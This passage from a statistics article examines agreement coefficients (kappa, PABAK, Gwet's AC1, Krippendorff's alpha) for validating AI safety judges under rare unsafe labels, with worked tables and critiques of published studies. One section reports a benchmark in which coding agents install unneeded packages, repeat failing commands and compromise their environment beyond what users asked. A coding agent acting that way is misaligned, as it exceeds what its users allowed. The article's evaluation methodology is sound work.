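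Gwet and Krippendorff disagree less than their tone suggests. Gwet wants a measure of how often raters agree, and says it shouldn't be used to find out whether a test detects a rare condition. Krippendorff wants to know whether the data can be trusted to identify the condition. An evaluator checking a safety judge nearly always needs to answer Krippendorff's question.

Kappa can be well above zero even when a behaviour is rare. Burn and colleagues also recorded whether each donkey clamped its tail down when someone walked behind it, and about 96% did not. The observers matched the trainer on at least 96% of donkeys, slightly less often than for gait, but kappa was 0.68. This time the observers did recognise many of the rare cases, the donkeys that clamped their tails.

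### When the sample holds too little information

Krippendorff's example has its own weakness, because the conclusion about the test depends on one diagnosis in 1,000. If the second doctor had picked the same person as the first, kappa would have been 1 instead of −0.001. It is reasonable to say that these data give no grounds for trusting the test, but they don't show that it is useless.

When the labels hardly vary, the data provide little information about how reliable the labelling is. Krippendorff (2011) proposes two measures of that information, to report alongside a coefficient such as alpha, and compares them to the power of a statistical test (the probability that the test detects a real effect). A near-zero coefficient from a sample with almost no positives is then like a null result from a tiny trial.

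Feng and Zhao (2016), in *Do Not Force Agreement*, reject this defence. They accuse Krippendorff of changing the definition of reliability from different people arriving at the same interpretation to researchers' ability to rely on the data. They have a point about the wording, since Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, introduces alpha as a measure of agreement among observers. But in the same paragraph he says the question is how far the data can be trusted to represent something worth analysing, so he included the broader meaning too.

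Feng and Zhao's other objection, which matters more in practice, is that the paradox persists even when the data contain enough information by Krippendorff's own criteria, as Feng had shown in 2013. The earlier example of a judge with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 shows that they are right. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the judge found 90 of 100 unsafe outputs, which is ample evidence of high recall, but its kappa was only 0.03.

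That low kappa is a warning about false alarms, which make up more than 98% of the judge's flags. An evaluator may accept them if people review every flag before anyone acts on it. But if a published rate of unsafe behaviour is calculated from unreviewed flags, it will be about fifty times too high.

### The bar-length experiment

Zhao and colleagues base much of their argument on an experiment that members of the same group published in 2022. More than 300 people in 53 cities judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew every right answer. They combined the judgments into 384 rating sessions, each containing 100 items that two people had rated. The sessions differed in difficulty, in the number of answer categories and in how evenly the right answers were spread, from 50/50 to 99/1.

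To test the coefficients, the researchers needed a measure of true reliability. They reasoned that two people guessing between two bars of similar length will both pick the wrong one as often as they both pick the right one. So they doubled the share of items on which both raters gave the same wrong answer to estimate chance agreement. They then subtracted this from observed agreement to get true reliability, which averaged 0.56.

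They then compared seven measures with it:

| Measure | Directional *r*² with true reliability | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's coefficient | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Perreault and Leigh's index (the square root of the one above) | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Kappa, pi and alpha | 0.31 | 0.24 |

Directional *r*² is the squared correlation with its sign kept, so 1 would mean perfect prediction. Percent agreement, which chance correction was meant to improve on, predicted true reliability best. Kappa, pi and alpha predicted it worst, and they correlated almost as strongly with how evenly the answers were split (0.29) as with true reliability. As the split went from 50/50 to 99/1, the three coefficients fell from about 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability barely changed.

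The kappa formula predicts a fall of about that size. For two raters who independently give the right answer 80% of the time on both classes, kappa is 0.36 when the classes are even and 0.02 when the split is 99/1. The experiment confirms with real raters that kappa depends on the class split as well as on skill.

High accuracy in both raters is only weak evidence that a low kappa is wrong. Suppose two raters each label 80% of the items in each class correctly, with independent errors, and 10 of 1,000 items are from the rare class. Each rater labels 8 of the 10 correctly but also puts the rare label on 198 of the other 990, so only 8 of the rater's 206 rare labels are right. The two raters agree on 68% of items, which fairly reflects how often they are right overall. But their kappa is 0.02, which is more informative for somebody who has to act on the rare labels.

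The experiment's measure of true reliability is also a problem because it pools both classes, so the rare class hardly counts at a 99/1 split. If two raters put the common label on all 100 items in a session, they agree on every item and are both wrong on one. Doubling that 1% rate of shared errors gives a chance agreement of 2%, and hence a true reliability of 98%, even though both raters missed the only rare item.

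The design made this unlikely. The researchers told the raters nothing about how common each answer would be, so the raters had no reason to fall back on the common one. A difference in length is presumably about as hard to see whichever bar is longer, so the error rate was probably similar for both classes. Under those conditions, overall accuracy is a decent guide to accuracy on the rare class. But a safety judge can be far better at passing safe outputs than at catching unsafe ones, in which case its overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it catches unsafe outputs.

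Zhao and colleagues note that some researchers, citing the 2022 experiment, have begun to report only percent agreement. That would be a step backwards for a safety judge, because judge N gets 98% without flagging anything. Zhao and colleagues recommend choosing two or more measures whose faults do the least harm in the given situation.

### Flags that disappear in translation

A table in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* may soon be the standard safety example of high agreement with a low coefficient. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six language models judge 300 responses to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for decisions about people. Each judge saw every response in English and in five translations. The researchers used no human labels and instead compared each judge's verdicts across languages, on the assumption that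 translation shouldn't change whether a response is safe.

The first two columns of figures below come from the paper, and the other two are approximations calculated from them. Dividing the observed disagreement by 1 − α gives the expected disagreement, which is close to 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of verdicts with the judge's less common label. The chance that this label recurs in another language is then about *p* + α(1 − *p*).

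| Judge | Same verdict across languages | Alpha | Verdicts with the rarer label | Chance that the rarer label recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 100% | undefined | 0% | – |
| Gemma | 98.75% | 0.29 | 0.9% | 30% |
| Command-A | 98.67% | 0.09 | 0.7% | 10% |
| Llama | 98.07% | 0.51 | 2% | 52% |
| Gemini | 87.25% | 0.46 | 14% | 53% |
| Haiku | 80.04% | 0.58 | 39% | 74% |

Command-A's alpha of 0.09 is a warning about its flags, even though its raw agreement is slightly higher than Llama's. Command-A used its rarer label, presumably "unsafe", for only about 13 of 1,800 verdicts, and nearly always for one language version of a response and not the others. When Llama used its rarer label, it gave the same label to another language version about half the time. The warning is based on few flags, and alpha does not measure whether either judge's flags were correct.

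GPT-4o-Mini gave every response the same verdict in all six languages. That is perfect consistency, and judge N would achieve it too. (GPT-4o-Mini had also written the responses.)

The paper interprets such figures in both ways. Its methods section warns that rare labels may lower alpha and kappa even when judges often agree, and recommends checking raw agreement. Its results section attributes high raw agreement with a low alpha to label prevalence "rather than genuine evaluation reliability". The results section's interpretation fits Command-A's safety verdicts better.

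When judging whether each response was a refusal, Command-A and Gemma each agreed with themselves 99.89% of the time, but with an alpha of 0.00. A single stray "refusal" among 1,800 verdicts produces exactly these two numbers. The responses contained almost no refusals, so a judge that kept answering "no" was probably right. Here we can conclude only that the sample couldn't test whether the judges recognise a refusal.

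### Coding agents and a kappa of −0.01

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how often coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands, do things the user never asked for. Three annotators labelled 200 randomly chosen runs, and the majority label served as the reference for three automated judges. Two of the criteria were environment violations, such as installing an unnecessary package, and resource violations, such as repeating a failing command.

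| Judge | Environment: agreement | Environment: kappa | Resources: agreement | Resources: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5% | −0.01 | 93.5% | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0% | −0.01 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.0% | −0.01 | 48.0% | 0.01 |

Do and colleagues write that language models agree strongly with humans on both criteria, and attribute the low kappas largely to Feinstein and Cicchetti's paradox. They explain that violations of these criteria were rare, so expected agreement was close to 1 and a few disagreements pushed kappa below zero.

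That describes the arithmetic correctly, but it leaves out what the judges must have done to get such a value. Suppose that the humans flag two of 200 runs and a judge also flags two. Kappa then depends on how many flags they share:

| Shared flags | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | −0.01 |
| 1 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 |

Violations are equally rare in all three rows. A kappa of −0.01 is consistent with a judge that found neither violation, and finding one would have raised kappa to about 0.5. Rarity makes kappa very sensitive to the number of shared flags, but it doesn't make kappa negative when there are any.

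The published figures imply that Claude and the humans never flagged the same run for either kind of violation. They disagreed on four of the 200 runs, so *bc* is at most 2 × 2 = 4. One shared flag would make *ad* at least 195. Kappa is negative here, which requires *ad* to be smaller than *bc*, so *a* must be 0. The same argument works for Gemini.

Each judge faced the same human labels, and only one set of counts fits all the rounded figures for each criterion:

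| Judge | Environment: violations found | Environment: false alarms | Resources: violations found | Resources: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 1 | 14 | 0 of 3 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 1 | 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 of 1 | 51 | 2 of 3 | 103 |

These counts don't support "strong agreement" in any sense that matters for finding violations, but they don't establish that the judges have poor recall either. Only one run had an environment violation. Even a good judge might miss it, and the human label could be wrong.

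The false alarms are more informative. Do and colleagues chose Gemini as the benchmark's main judge, and in this sample it flagged 14 runs for environment violations. The humans flagged one, and it wasn't among the 14. The paper's abstract also relies on Gemini's verdicts when it says that agents silently compromised the integrity of their environment in 53% of cases. That figure is for one combination of agent and model on one type of task. A random sample of 200 runs would include only a few from that combination, so the 53% could still be right, but the validation gives no reason to believe it.

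Do and colleagues also read the judges' reasoning and found that most disagreements came from runs with exceptionally long logs. They suspect the judges lose track of what an agent has done over a long run. If so, the judges have a real weakness, and the statistical explanation draws attention away from it.

Claude clearly failed as a judge on another criterion in the same study, whether the agent had read the files it needed and no others. Gemini's agreement of 96.5% and kappa of 0.85 imply that the humans flagged roughly 27 of the 200 runs. Claude agreed with the humans on 85% of runs, slightly less often than a judge that flagged nothing would have. Together with its kappa of 0.08, this means that it found no more than about three of the 27. A shortage of positives cannot explain that kappa.

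### How to read a low kappa

An evaluator who meets high agreement and a low kappa can usually work out the reason from the four counts.

**Cell *a*, the number of unsafe outputs that the judge flagged, is worth checking.** If a paper doesn't report it, a negative kappa may be enough to show that it is 0. Kappa is negative only when *ad* is less than *bc*. With *D* disagreements among *n* outputs, *bc* is at most *D*²/4, while a single shared flag makes *ad* at least *n* − *D* − 1 (provided that the raters also share some "safe" labels). A negative kappa therefore means that *a* is 0 if *D*²/4 is less than *n* − *D* − 1, which is true for up to 26 disagreements among 200 outputs and up to 61 among 1,000.

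**The number of positives in the reference, *a* + *c*, limits what the sample can show about recall.** If there are none, it shows nothing. If there are *k*, a judge with the lowest acceptable recall, *r*, would miss them all with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*, assuming that its misses are independent. For an acceptable recall of 80%, that is 20% with one positive, 4% with two and 0.8% with three. So Gemini's miss on the single environment violation doesn't establish whether its recall is acceptable. Missing all three resource violations is fairly strong evidence that its recall is below 80%, but a judge with a recall of 50% would also miss all three one time in eight.

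**The judge's flags are worth checking separately.** A sample with too few positives to estimate recall may still contain many flags, and if nearly all of them are false alarms, the judge has a problem regardless of its recall. False alarms are also the likely explanation when kappa is low even though the judge finds most of a large number of positives.

De Vet and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for positive and negative ratings. In the example where each rater flags two outputs and they have none in common, agreement is 0% on "unsafe" and 99% on "safe". Those two figures are much harder to misread than 98% overall.

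If the sample contains too few positives, the remedy is to label more outputs that are likely to be unsafe. Switching to a different coefficient won't add the missing evidence. AC1, for instance, would be 0.98 for the same example.

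## Choosing another coefficient: PABAK, Gwet's AC1 and Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers cite class imbalance both as a reason to use kappa and as a reason to avoid it. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (2026), a study of replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, chose kappa because it handles imbalance well. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), which used language models to select relevant papers for literature reviews, rejected kappa as unsuited to imbalance and used Gwet's AC1.

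The usual alternatives to kappa are PABAK, AC1 and Krippendorff's alpha. They differ mainly in how they define expected agreement. Two symbols keep the formulas short. *D* is the observed disagreement, $1 - A_o$, and $\bar p$ is the average of the two raters' "unsafe" rates, which is 0.02 for judge H and 0.028 for judge M. (Gwet writes π for this average, the letter used above for prevalence.)

### PABAK

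PABAK sets expected agreement at one half:

$$PABAK = \frac{A_o - \tfrac12}{1 - \tfrac12} = 2A_o - 1 = 1 - 2D$$

For two classes, PABAK is the 1954 coefficient of Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein, which models guessing as a fair coin toss. *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a chapter of Gwet's handbook, lists Guttman (1945), Holley and Guilford (1964), Maxwell (1977) and Brennan and Prediger (1981) among those who came up with it independently, so papers may call it the G-index or the Brennan-Prediger coefficient.

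The name PABAK comes from Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's identity, in which kappa equals PABAK when the prevalence and bias indices are both 0. PABAK is the kappa of a hypothetical table with the same observed agreement, but with agreements split evenly between the two classes and disagreements split evenly between misses and false alarms. For judges N, H and M, that table has 490 outputs in each agreeing cell and 10 in each disagreeing cell. Judge N's table therefore contains 490 correct flags, although N never flagged anything.

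On a balanced sample, a judge's kappa would equal recall plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for judge N, 0.49 for judge H and 0.88 for judge M. PABAK is 0.96 for all three, so it doesn't estimate that kappa, although the term "prevalence-adjusted" suggests that it does.

As unsafe outputs become rarer, observed agreement approaches specificity, so PABAK approaches 2 × specificity − 1, which doesn't depend on recall. Red Owl (2013), a contributor to a mailing list for users of the statistics program Stata, posted code for PABAK with an example of 100 items. Both raters choose the common label for 95 items and disagree on the other five, so they never agree on the rare label. PABAK is 0.90, while kappa is −0.02.

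The case for PABAK is strongest in a study that compares many rating scales on the same items. Quarfoot and Levine (2016), in *How Robust Are Multirater Interrater Reliability Indices to Changes in Frequency Distribution?*, describe eight experts who rated 12 geometry problems on 14 nine-point scales. The researchers had picked problems that varied in difficulty, but on some other scales the ratings bunched together. For "authenticity", the coefficients ranged from 0.11 to 0.74. Quarfoot and Levine recommend the Brennan-Prediger coefficient and AC2, a version of AC1 that gives partial credit for near misses, because these change little with the spread of the ratings when agreement stays the same. PABAK with two classes has this property by definition, since it depends only on observed agreement.

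With *q* categories, expected agreement becomes 1/*q*, so unused categories raise the coefficient, as Scott objected long ago. Gwet replies that adding dummy categories to raise a coefficient is malpractice by the researcher, not a flaw in the statistic. But a scale can have unused categories without any intent to inflate the coefficient. If raters use only two points of a five-point severity scale and agree on 80% of outputs, the coefficient is 0.75, compared with 0.60 for the same labels on a two-point scale.

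### How Gwet derived AC1

AC1 takes its expected agreement from how evenly the raters use the two labels:

$$AC1 = \frac{A_o - 2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, derives this from a model of guessing:

1. For each output, a rater either knows the right label or tosses a fair coin. An agreement is a chance agreement if at least one of the raters tossed a coin.
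2. An ideal coefficient would remove the chance agreements and calculate the share of the remaining outputs on which the raters agree. This gives the usual formula, with expected agreement equal to the share of all outputs that are chance agreements.
3. If one rater tosses a fair coin, the two labels match half the time, whatever the other rater does. Expected agreement is therefore half the share of outputs on which somebody tossed a coin.
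4. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet approximates it. A two-valued label has a variance of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, which is largest, at 1/4, when the labels split evenly, as they would under pure coin tossing. Gwet uses the ratio of the actual variance to this maximum, $4\bar p(1-\bar p)$.
5. Half of that is $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$.

For judge H, the approximation implies that somebody guessed on 4 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 7.8% of outputs. Expected agreement is half of this, 3.9%, compared with 96.08% for kappa. AC1 is therefore (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.979.

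The fourth step is the weakest. Fair coins produce an even split, but an even split can have other causes. If half of the outputs are unsafe and two careful raters label every one correctly, the formula puts the share of guessed outputs at 100%. (AC1 is still 1, because the raters never disagree.)

The approximation is much better when one class is rare, the case Gwet was trying to fix. Suppose that no output is unsafe and each rater tosses a coin with probability θ. Every "unsafe" label then comes from a coin, so $\bar p$ is θ/2 and $4\bar p(1-\bar p)$ is 2θ − θ², which is exactly the probability that at least one of the two raters tosses a coin.

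Gwet also ran a simulation in which 95% of items were positive. Either both raters classified 5% of items by coin toss, or one did so for 20% and the other for 5%. Over 500 samples at each of four sample sizes, AC1 was on average within about 2% of the true reliability, while kappa and Scott's pi underestimated it by 32% to 63%. If raters do guess this way, AC1 is clearly the better estimate.

A safety judge may not guess like that. A rater who tosses a coin for 5% of items, and is otherwise right, labels 97.5% of each class correctly. Judge H labels 99% of safe outputs correctly but only 50% of unsafe ones. To fit the model, it would have to toss a coin for every unsafe output but for only about 2% of safe ones.

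Judge N fits even less well, because it answers "safe" every time. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, another chapter of the handbook, Gwet argues that if all items end up in one category, the raters "must know what they are doing". Gwet also defends the fair coin there, arguing that a rater who chooses a category because it seems more likely isn't choosing at random. But a judge that answers "safe" when in doubt, because most outputs are safe, is choosing in this way. Under Gwet's definition, its agreements don't count as chance agreement, even though they are no evidence that it can recognise an unsafe output.

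Statisticians who accept the division into easy and doubtful items can still reach different coefficients. Aickin's (1990) coefficient, also called alpha but unrelated to Krippendorff's, removes chance agreements from the numerator but keeps all items in the denominator. In the handbook's example, two clinicians sort 100 patients with back pain into three syndromes and agree on 65. Kappa is 0.32, Aickin's coefficient is 0.40 and AC1 is 0.53. Moss (2023) describes a wider family of guessing models that includes the easy-and-doubtful kind.

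### Vach and Gerke's objections to AC1

AC1 has become popular. Annual citations of Gwet's 2008 paper rose from three in 2010 to 160 in 2021, and a letter to a medical journal criticised researchers for using kappa instead of AC1. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) reports these citation counts and argues that the two coefficients measure different things.

Vach and Gerke object mainly to AC1's chance term, which they find counterintuitive. Suppose two raters label independently at random and each calls a share $\bar p$ of outputs unsafe. The probability that the first says "unsafe" and the second "safe" is $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and the reverse has the same probability, so they disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. Kappa compares observed agreement with expected agreement, but AC1 compares it with this expected disagreement.

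This alone doesn't refute Gwet's derivation, because the same formula can give both the expected disagreement between independent raters and the chance agreement between raters who sometimes choose by coin toss. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), which compares human and model judgments of search results, even gives the disagreement baseline as the reason AC1 is more stable. Vach and Gerke's other objections, about what follows from this baseline, are harder to answer.

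If observed agreement stays the same, AC1 rises and kappa falls as the labels become more lopsided. Vach and Gerke think kappa behaves correctly, because high agreement is easier to reach when both raters use one label for nearly everything.

AC1 can also be close to 1 for raters whose labels are unrelated. The earlier pair of raters, who each call a random 2% of outputs unsafe, would have an AC1 of 0.96 and a kappa of 0. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) gives the common explanation that an AC1 of 0 means chance-level agreement, as it does for kappa, but this example contradicts it. At these label rates, AC1 would be 0 only if the raters agreed on 3.9% of outputs, which is impossible when both call 98% of them safe.

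AC1 can be high even when raters agree as little as their label rates allow. In Vach and Gerke's example, two raters each give a positive label to 90 of 100 items:

| | Rater B: positive | Rater B: negative |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: positive** | 80 | 10 |
| **Rater A: negative** | 10 | 0 |

They agree on 80%, and with these label rates they couldn't agree on less. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

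The rarer one label is, the higher this minimum becomes. Disagreement can't exceed $2\bar p$ when "unsafe" is the rarer label, because each disagreement uses up one "unsafe" label. So the lowest possible AC1 is

$$1 - \frac{2\bar p}{1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p)}$$

Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe, and a judge misses all 20 and flags 20 safe ones instead. The average "unsafe" rate is 2%, and Gwet's AC1 is 0.958, even though the judge is wrong about every output that either it or the reference labels unsafe.

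In the table Gwet uses to introduce kappa's problem, the two raters, like Krippendorff's two doctors, never agree on a case of the rare class. Both put 118 of 125 people in the positive category. Of the other seven, one rater puts two in the negative category and the other rater puts the remaining five there. Gwet calls the pi of −0.03 paradoxical because one would intuitively expect high reliability here. AC1 is 0.94.

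Vach and Gerke also dispute the simulation. They find it unsurprising that AC1 came closest to the "true" reliability, because Gwet defined that reliability within the same guessing model that produced AC1. They are right that the simulation can't show that the model describes real raters, but it does show that the approximation in the fourth step of the derivation works under the model when one class is rare.

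None of the posts listed on Gwet's *Inter-Rater Reliability Blog* replies to Vach and Gerke, and the latest dates from January 2023, four months before their paper appeared. The closest he comes to an answer is something he had already told Krippendorff, that detecting a rare trait is a separate topic from agreement. He made a related concession in *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002), where he wrote that chance-corrected coefficients give a broad picture and that a researcher with a question about one category should calculate agreement for that category. On that view, a high AC1 is not meant to show that a judge finds unsafe outputs.

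### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Like Scott's pi, it models chance by pooling the labels of all the raters and pairing them at random.

The calculation uses a coincidence matrix, which counts pairs of labels instead of outputs. In an example from Krippendorff, Meg and Owen label ten items 0 or 1. With 1 read as "unsafe" (U) and 0 as "safe" (S), their labels are:

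| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meg | S | U | S | S | S | S | S | S | U | S |
| Owen | U | U | U | S | S | U | S | S | S | S |

Each item goes into the matrix twice, once in each order. Item 1 adds one safe–unsafe pair and one unsafe–safe pair, and item 2 adds two unsafe–unsafe pairs. The ten items give 20 entries:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
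|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| **Unsafe** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| **Total** | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Eight of the 20 entries are mismatches, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Expected disagreement is the chance that two of the 20 labels, drawn at random, differ, which is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 = 0.095.

The 19 in that calculation is the small-sample correction, since only 19 labels remain after the first is drawn. Scott's pi uses 20 for both draws, which gives an expected disagreement of $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$ = 0.42 and a pi of 0.048. With two raters and two classes, this is the only difference between alpha and pi. For *n* outputs, alpha is larger by (1 − pi)/(2*n*), which is 0.048 here but no more than about 0.0005 for judges N, H and M. Gwet questions whether a small sample calls for any correction and, if it does, why the correction should be upwards.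 One reason for an upward correction is that a label can't be paired with itself, so random pairs mismatch slightly more often than Scott's formula implies.

The same matrix works for any number of raters. An output with *m* labels gives *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, each with a weight of 1/(*m* − 1), so the output adds *m* to the total. If three raters label an output unsafe, safe and safe, there are four mismatching pairs and two safe–safe pairs, each with a weight of one half. A missing label makes *m* smaller, and an output with a single label adds nothing because it forms no pairs.

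This flexibility is the strongest argument for alpha, since safety studies often have many raters who each label only some of the outputs. But AC1 and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient can also handle several raters and missing labels. Gwet compared the three coefficients on another of Krippendorff's examples, in which four observers sort 12 items into five categories and seven of the 48 labels are missing. Alpha is 0.743, AC1 is 0.775 and the Brennan-Prediger coefficient is 0.773, so the choice of coefficient makes little difference in this example, where no category accounts for more than a third of the labels.

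When an evaluator calculates one alpha for a judge and three human raters, only three of the six pairs of raters include the judge. If the humans agree well with one another, alpha can look acceptable even though the judge agrees with none of them.

Alpha is as sensitive to rarity as kappa. With two raters and a large sample, it is close to $1 - D / (2\bar p(1-\bar p))$, and the denominator shrinks towards 0 as "unsafe" labels become rare. At low rates, alpha is still useful because it is close to the share of "unsafe" labels that the other rater also gave. Judge H and the reference give 40 such labels in total, and the other rater also gave 20 of them (50%), while alpha is 0.49. For judge M, the share is 36 of 56 (64%) and alpha is 0.63.

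If every label is the same, any two labels drawn from the pool match, so observed and expected disagreement are both 0 and alpha is undefined (0/0). Alpha is defined for Judge N because the reference contains 20 "unsafe" labels, and its value is −0.01.

AC1 and PABAK are both 1 when every label is the same. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which compares two models' labels for research papers, reports AC1 and raw agreement for a group of papers where kappa is undefined because the study labels all belong to one class. But a defined value isn't necessarily informative, since judge N would get a perfect AC1 on any sample with no unsafe outputs.

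### The three judges compared

All three coefficients have the form 1 − *D*/*x*, and they differ in *x*, the expected disagreement:

| Coefficient | Value of *x* | As "unsafe" labels become rare |
|---|---|---|
| PABAK | 1/2 | stays at 1/2 |
| AC1 | $1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p)$ | approaches 1 |
| Alpha (nearly) | $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$ | approaches 0 |

When the raters' "unsafe" rates average one half, *x* is 1/2 in every row and the coefficients are equal, apart from alpha's small-sample correction. The choice between them therefore matters very little on a balanced sample. As "unsafe" labels become rare, AC1 approaches 1 − *D*, the observed agreement. With two classes, AC1 lies between PABAK and observed agreement, so it is between 0.96 and 0.98 for any judge with 98% agreement.

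| | Recall | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge N | 0% | 98% | 0 | 0.96 | 0.9796 | −0.01 |
| Judge H | 50% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.9792 | 0.49 |
| Judge M | 90% | 98% | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.9788 | 0.63 |

The judges' AC1 values can be told apart only at four decimal places, and they rank the judges in the wrong order. All three judges disagree with the reference equally often, so the judge that flags the fewest outputs has the lowest $\bar p$ and the highest AC1. These differences are too small to matter in practice, but an evaluator choosing by highest AC1 would pick the judge that never flags anything.

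The coefficients also move in different directions as prevalence changes. Here they are for the earlier judge with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, in a large sample:

| Prevalence | Precision | Observed agreement | PABAK | AC1 | Alpha | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 92.5% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 67% | 94.5% | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 15% | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
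| 0.1% | 2% | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

PABAK and AC1 improve on kappa in that neither collapses for a judge that is equally good in every row. But both rise as the judge's flags go from nearly always right to nearly always wrong, and both would barely change if the judge also missed every unsafe output. At a prevalence of 0.1%, reducing the judge's recall from 90% to 0% would lower AC1 by about 0.001.

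AC1 also has a smaller sampling error, which Gwet counts in its favour. In the simulation with 100 items, 5% of them labelled by coin toss, the standard deviation was about 0.03 for AC1 and 0.16 for kappa. This is partly because AC1 has little room to vary. At the average label rates in that simulation, it can't fall below 0.83 even if the raters never agree on the rare class. AC1's narrower interval therefore doesn't mean the sample contains more information about that class.

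*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* reports that, for groups of documents that nearly all had the same label, kappa dropped towards zero while AC1 continued to vary. The paper calls that variation meaningful, and it does reflect how often the model and the humans gave the same label. But AC1 is almost the same as observed agreement in such groups, so it adds little to the raw percentage.

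Replacing kappa with AC1 does less harm if the missed cases are reported too. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* reports AC1 together with "lost evidence", the number and percentage of relevant studies that a model wrongly excluded. For a safety judge, the equivalent is the number of unsafe outputs it missed and their share of all unsafe outputs.

### Why the Landis and Koch words do not fit AC1

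Many papers interpret AC1 using the verbal scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa. According to Vach and Gerke, this practice goes back at least to a 2013 paper by Wongpakaran, Gwet and colleagues. Vach and Gerke object that the scale was meant for kappa, not for every statistic with a maximum of 1, and that AC1 is usually higher than kappa, often by a lot. In their example, an AC1 of 0.76 would count as "substantial" on the scale, although the raters agreed as little as possible.

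With AC1, raw agreement alone can guarantee a label such as "almost perfect". AC1 is never lower than 1 − 2*D*, where *D* is the share of outputs on which the raters disagree, so agreement on at least 90.5% of outputs is always "almost perfect" and agreement on at least 80.5% is always at least "substantial". A judge that never flags anything is rated "almost perfect" if no more than about 16% of outputs are unsafe.

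*AnyGroundBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating events and objects in videos, had a second annotator repeat its quality checks, most of which ended in "acceptable". The annotators agreed on 91% of the checks, with an AC1 of 0.879. The paper calls this "substantial to near-perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale and concludes that its quality checks are highly reliable. But at 91% agreement AC1 can't be below 0.82, which already counts as "almost perfect" on that scale, even if the two annotators never rejected the same item.

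Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have its own verbal scale. Such a scale would be hard to construct because the lowest possible AC1 depends on the label rates. An AC1 of 0.96 is a good result when the classes are even, since it then requires 98% agreement. But when both raters call 2% of outputs unsafe, they would get 0.96 if each chose their 2% at random.

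## Splitting errors by class and weighing misses against false alarms

Observed agreement, kappa, PABAK, AC1 and alpha all stay the same when the judge and the reference swap places, so none of them shows whether a judge's errors are misses or false alarms.

### Opposite errors with the same score

The earlier comparison of 20 misses with 20 false alarms showed this for kappa, and the other coefficients do no better. Both judges here have *a* = 10 and *d* = 970:

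| | 20 misses | 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Alpha | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| PABAK | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| **Recall** | **33%** | **100%** |

The two samples contain different numbers of unsafe outputs. On a shared sample the scores no longer match exactly, but they can still come very close. Suppose two judges label the same 1,000 outputs, 20 of them unsafe:

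| | 10 misses, no false alarms | No misses, 20 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 99% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.662 | 0.658 |
| Alpha | 0.662 | 0.657 |
| PABAK | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | 0.990 | 0.979 |
| **Recall** | **50%** | **100%** |

Every coefficient puts the judge that misses half of the unsafe outputs slightly ahead of the one that finds them all.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of dangerous medical questions, tested OpenAI's moderation tool as a filter on users' questions. The tool blocked 46% of the harmful questions and only 0.1% of the harmless ones. If 2% of questions were harmful, its kappa would be 0.60. A filter that blocked every harmful question and 2.6% of the harmless ones would have the same kappa. The paper recommends the tool as an extra filter but not as the main defence. That advice is sensible, but it can't be inferred from kappa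 alone.

### Positive and negative agreement

Why does kappa treat ten misses and 20 false alarms as nearly equal? When *d* is far larger than the other cells, only the terms that contain it matter, and the formula in the four counts shrinks to

$$\kappa \approx \frac{2ad}{d(2a+b+c)} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}$$

This gives 20/30 for one judge and 40/60 for the other, or 0.67 for both.

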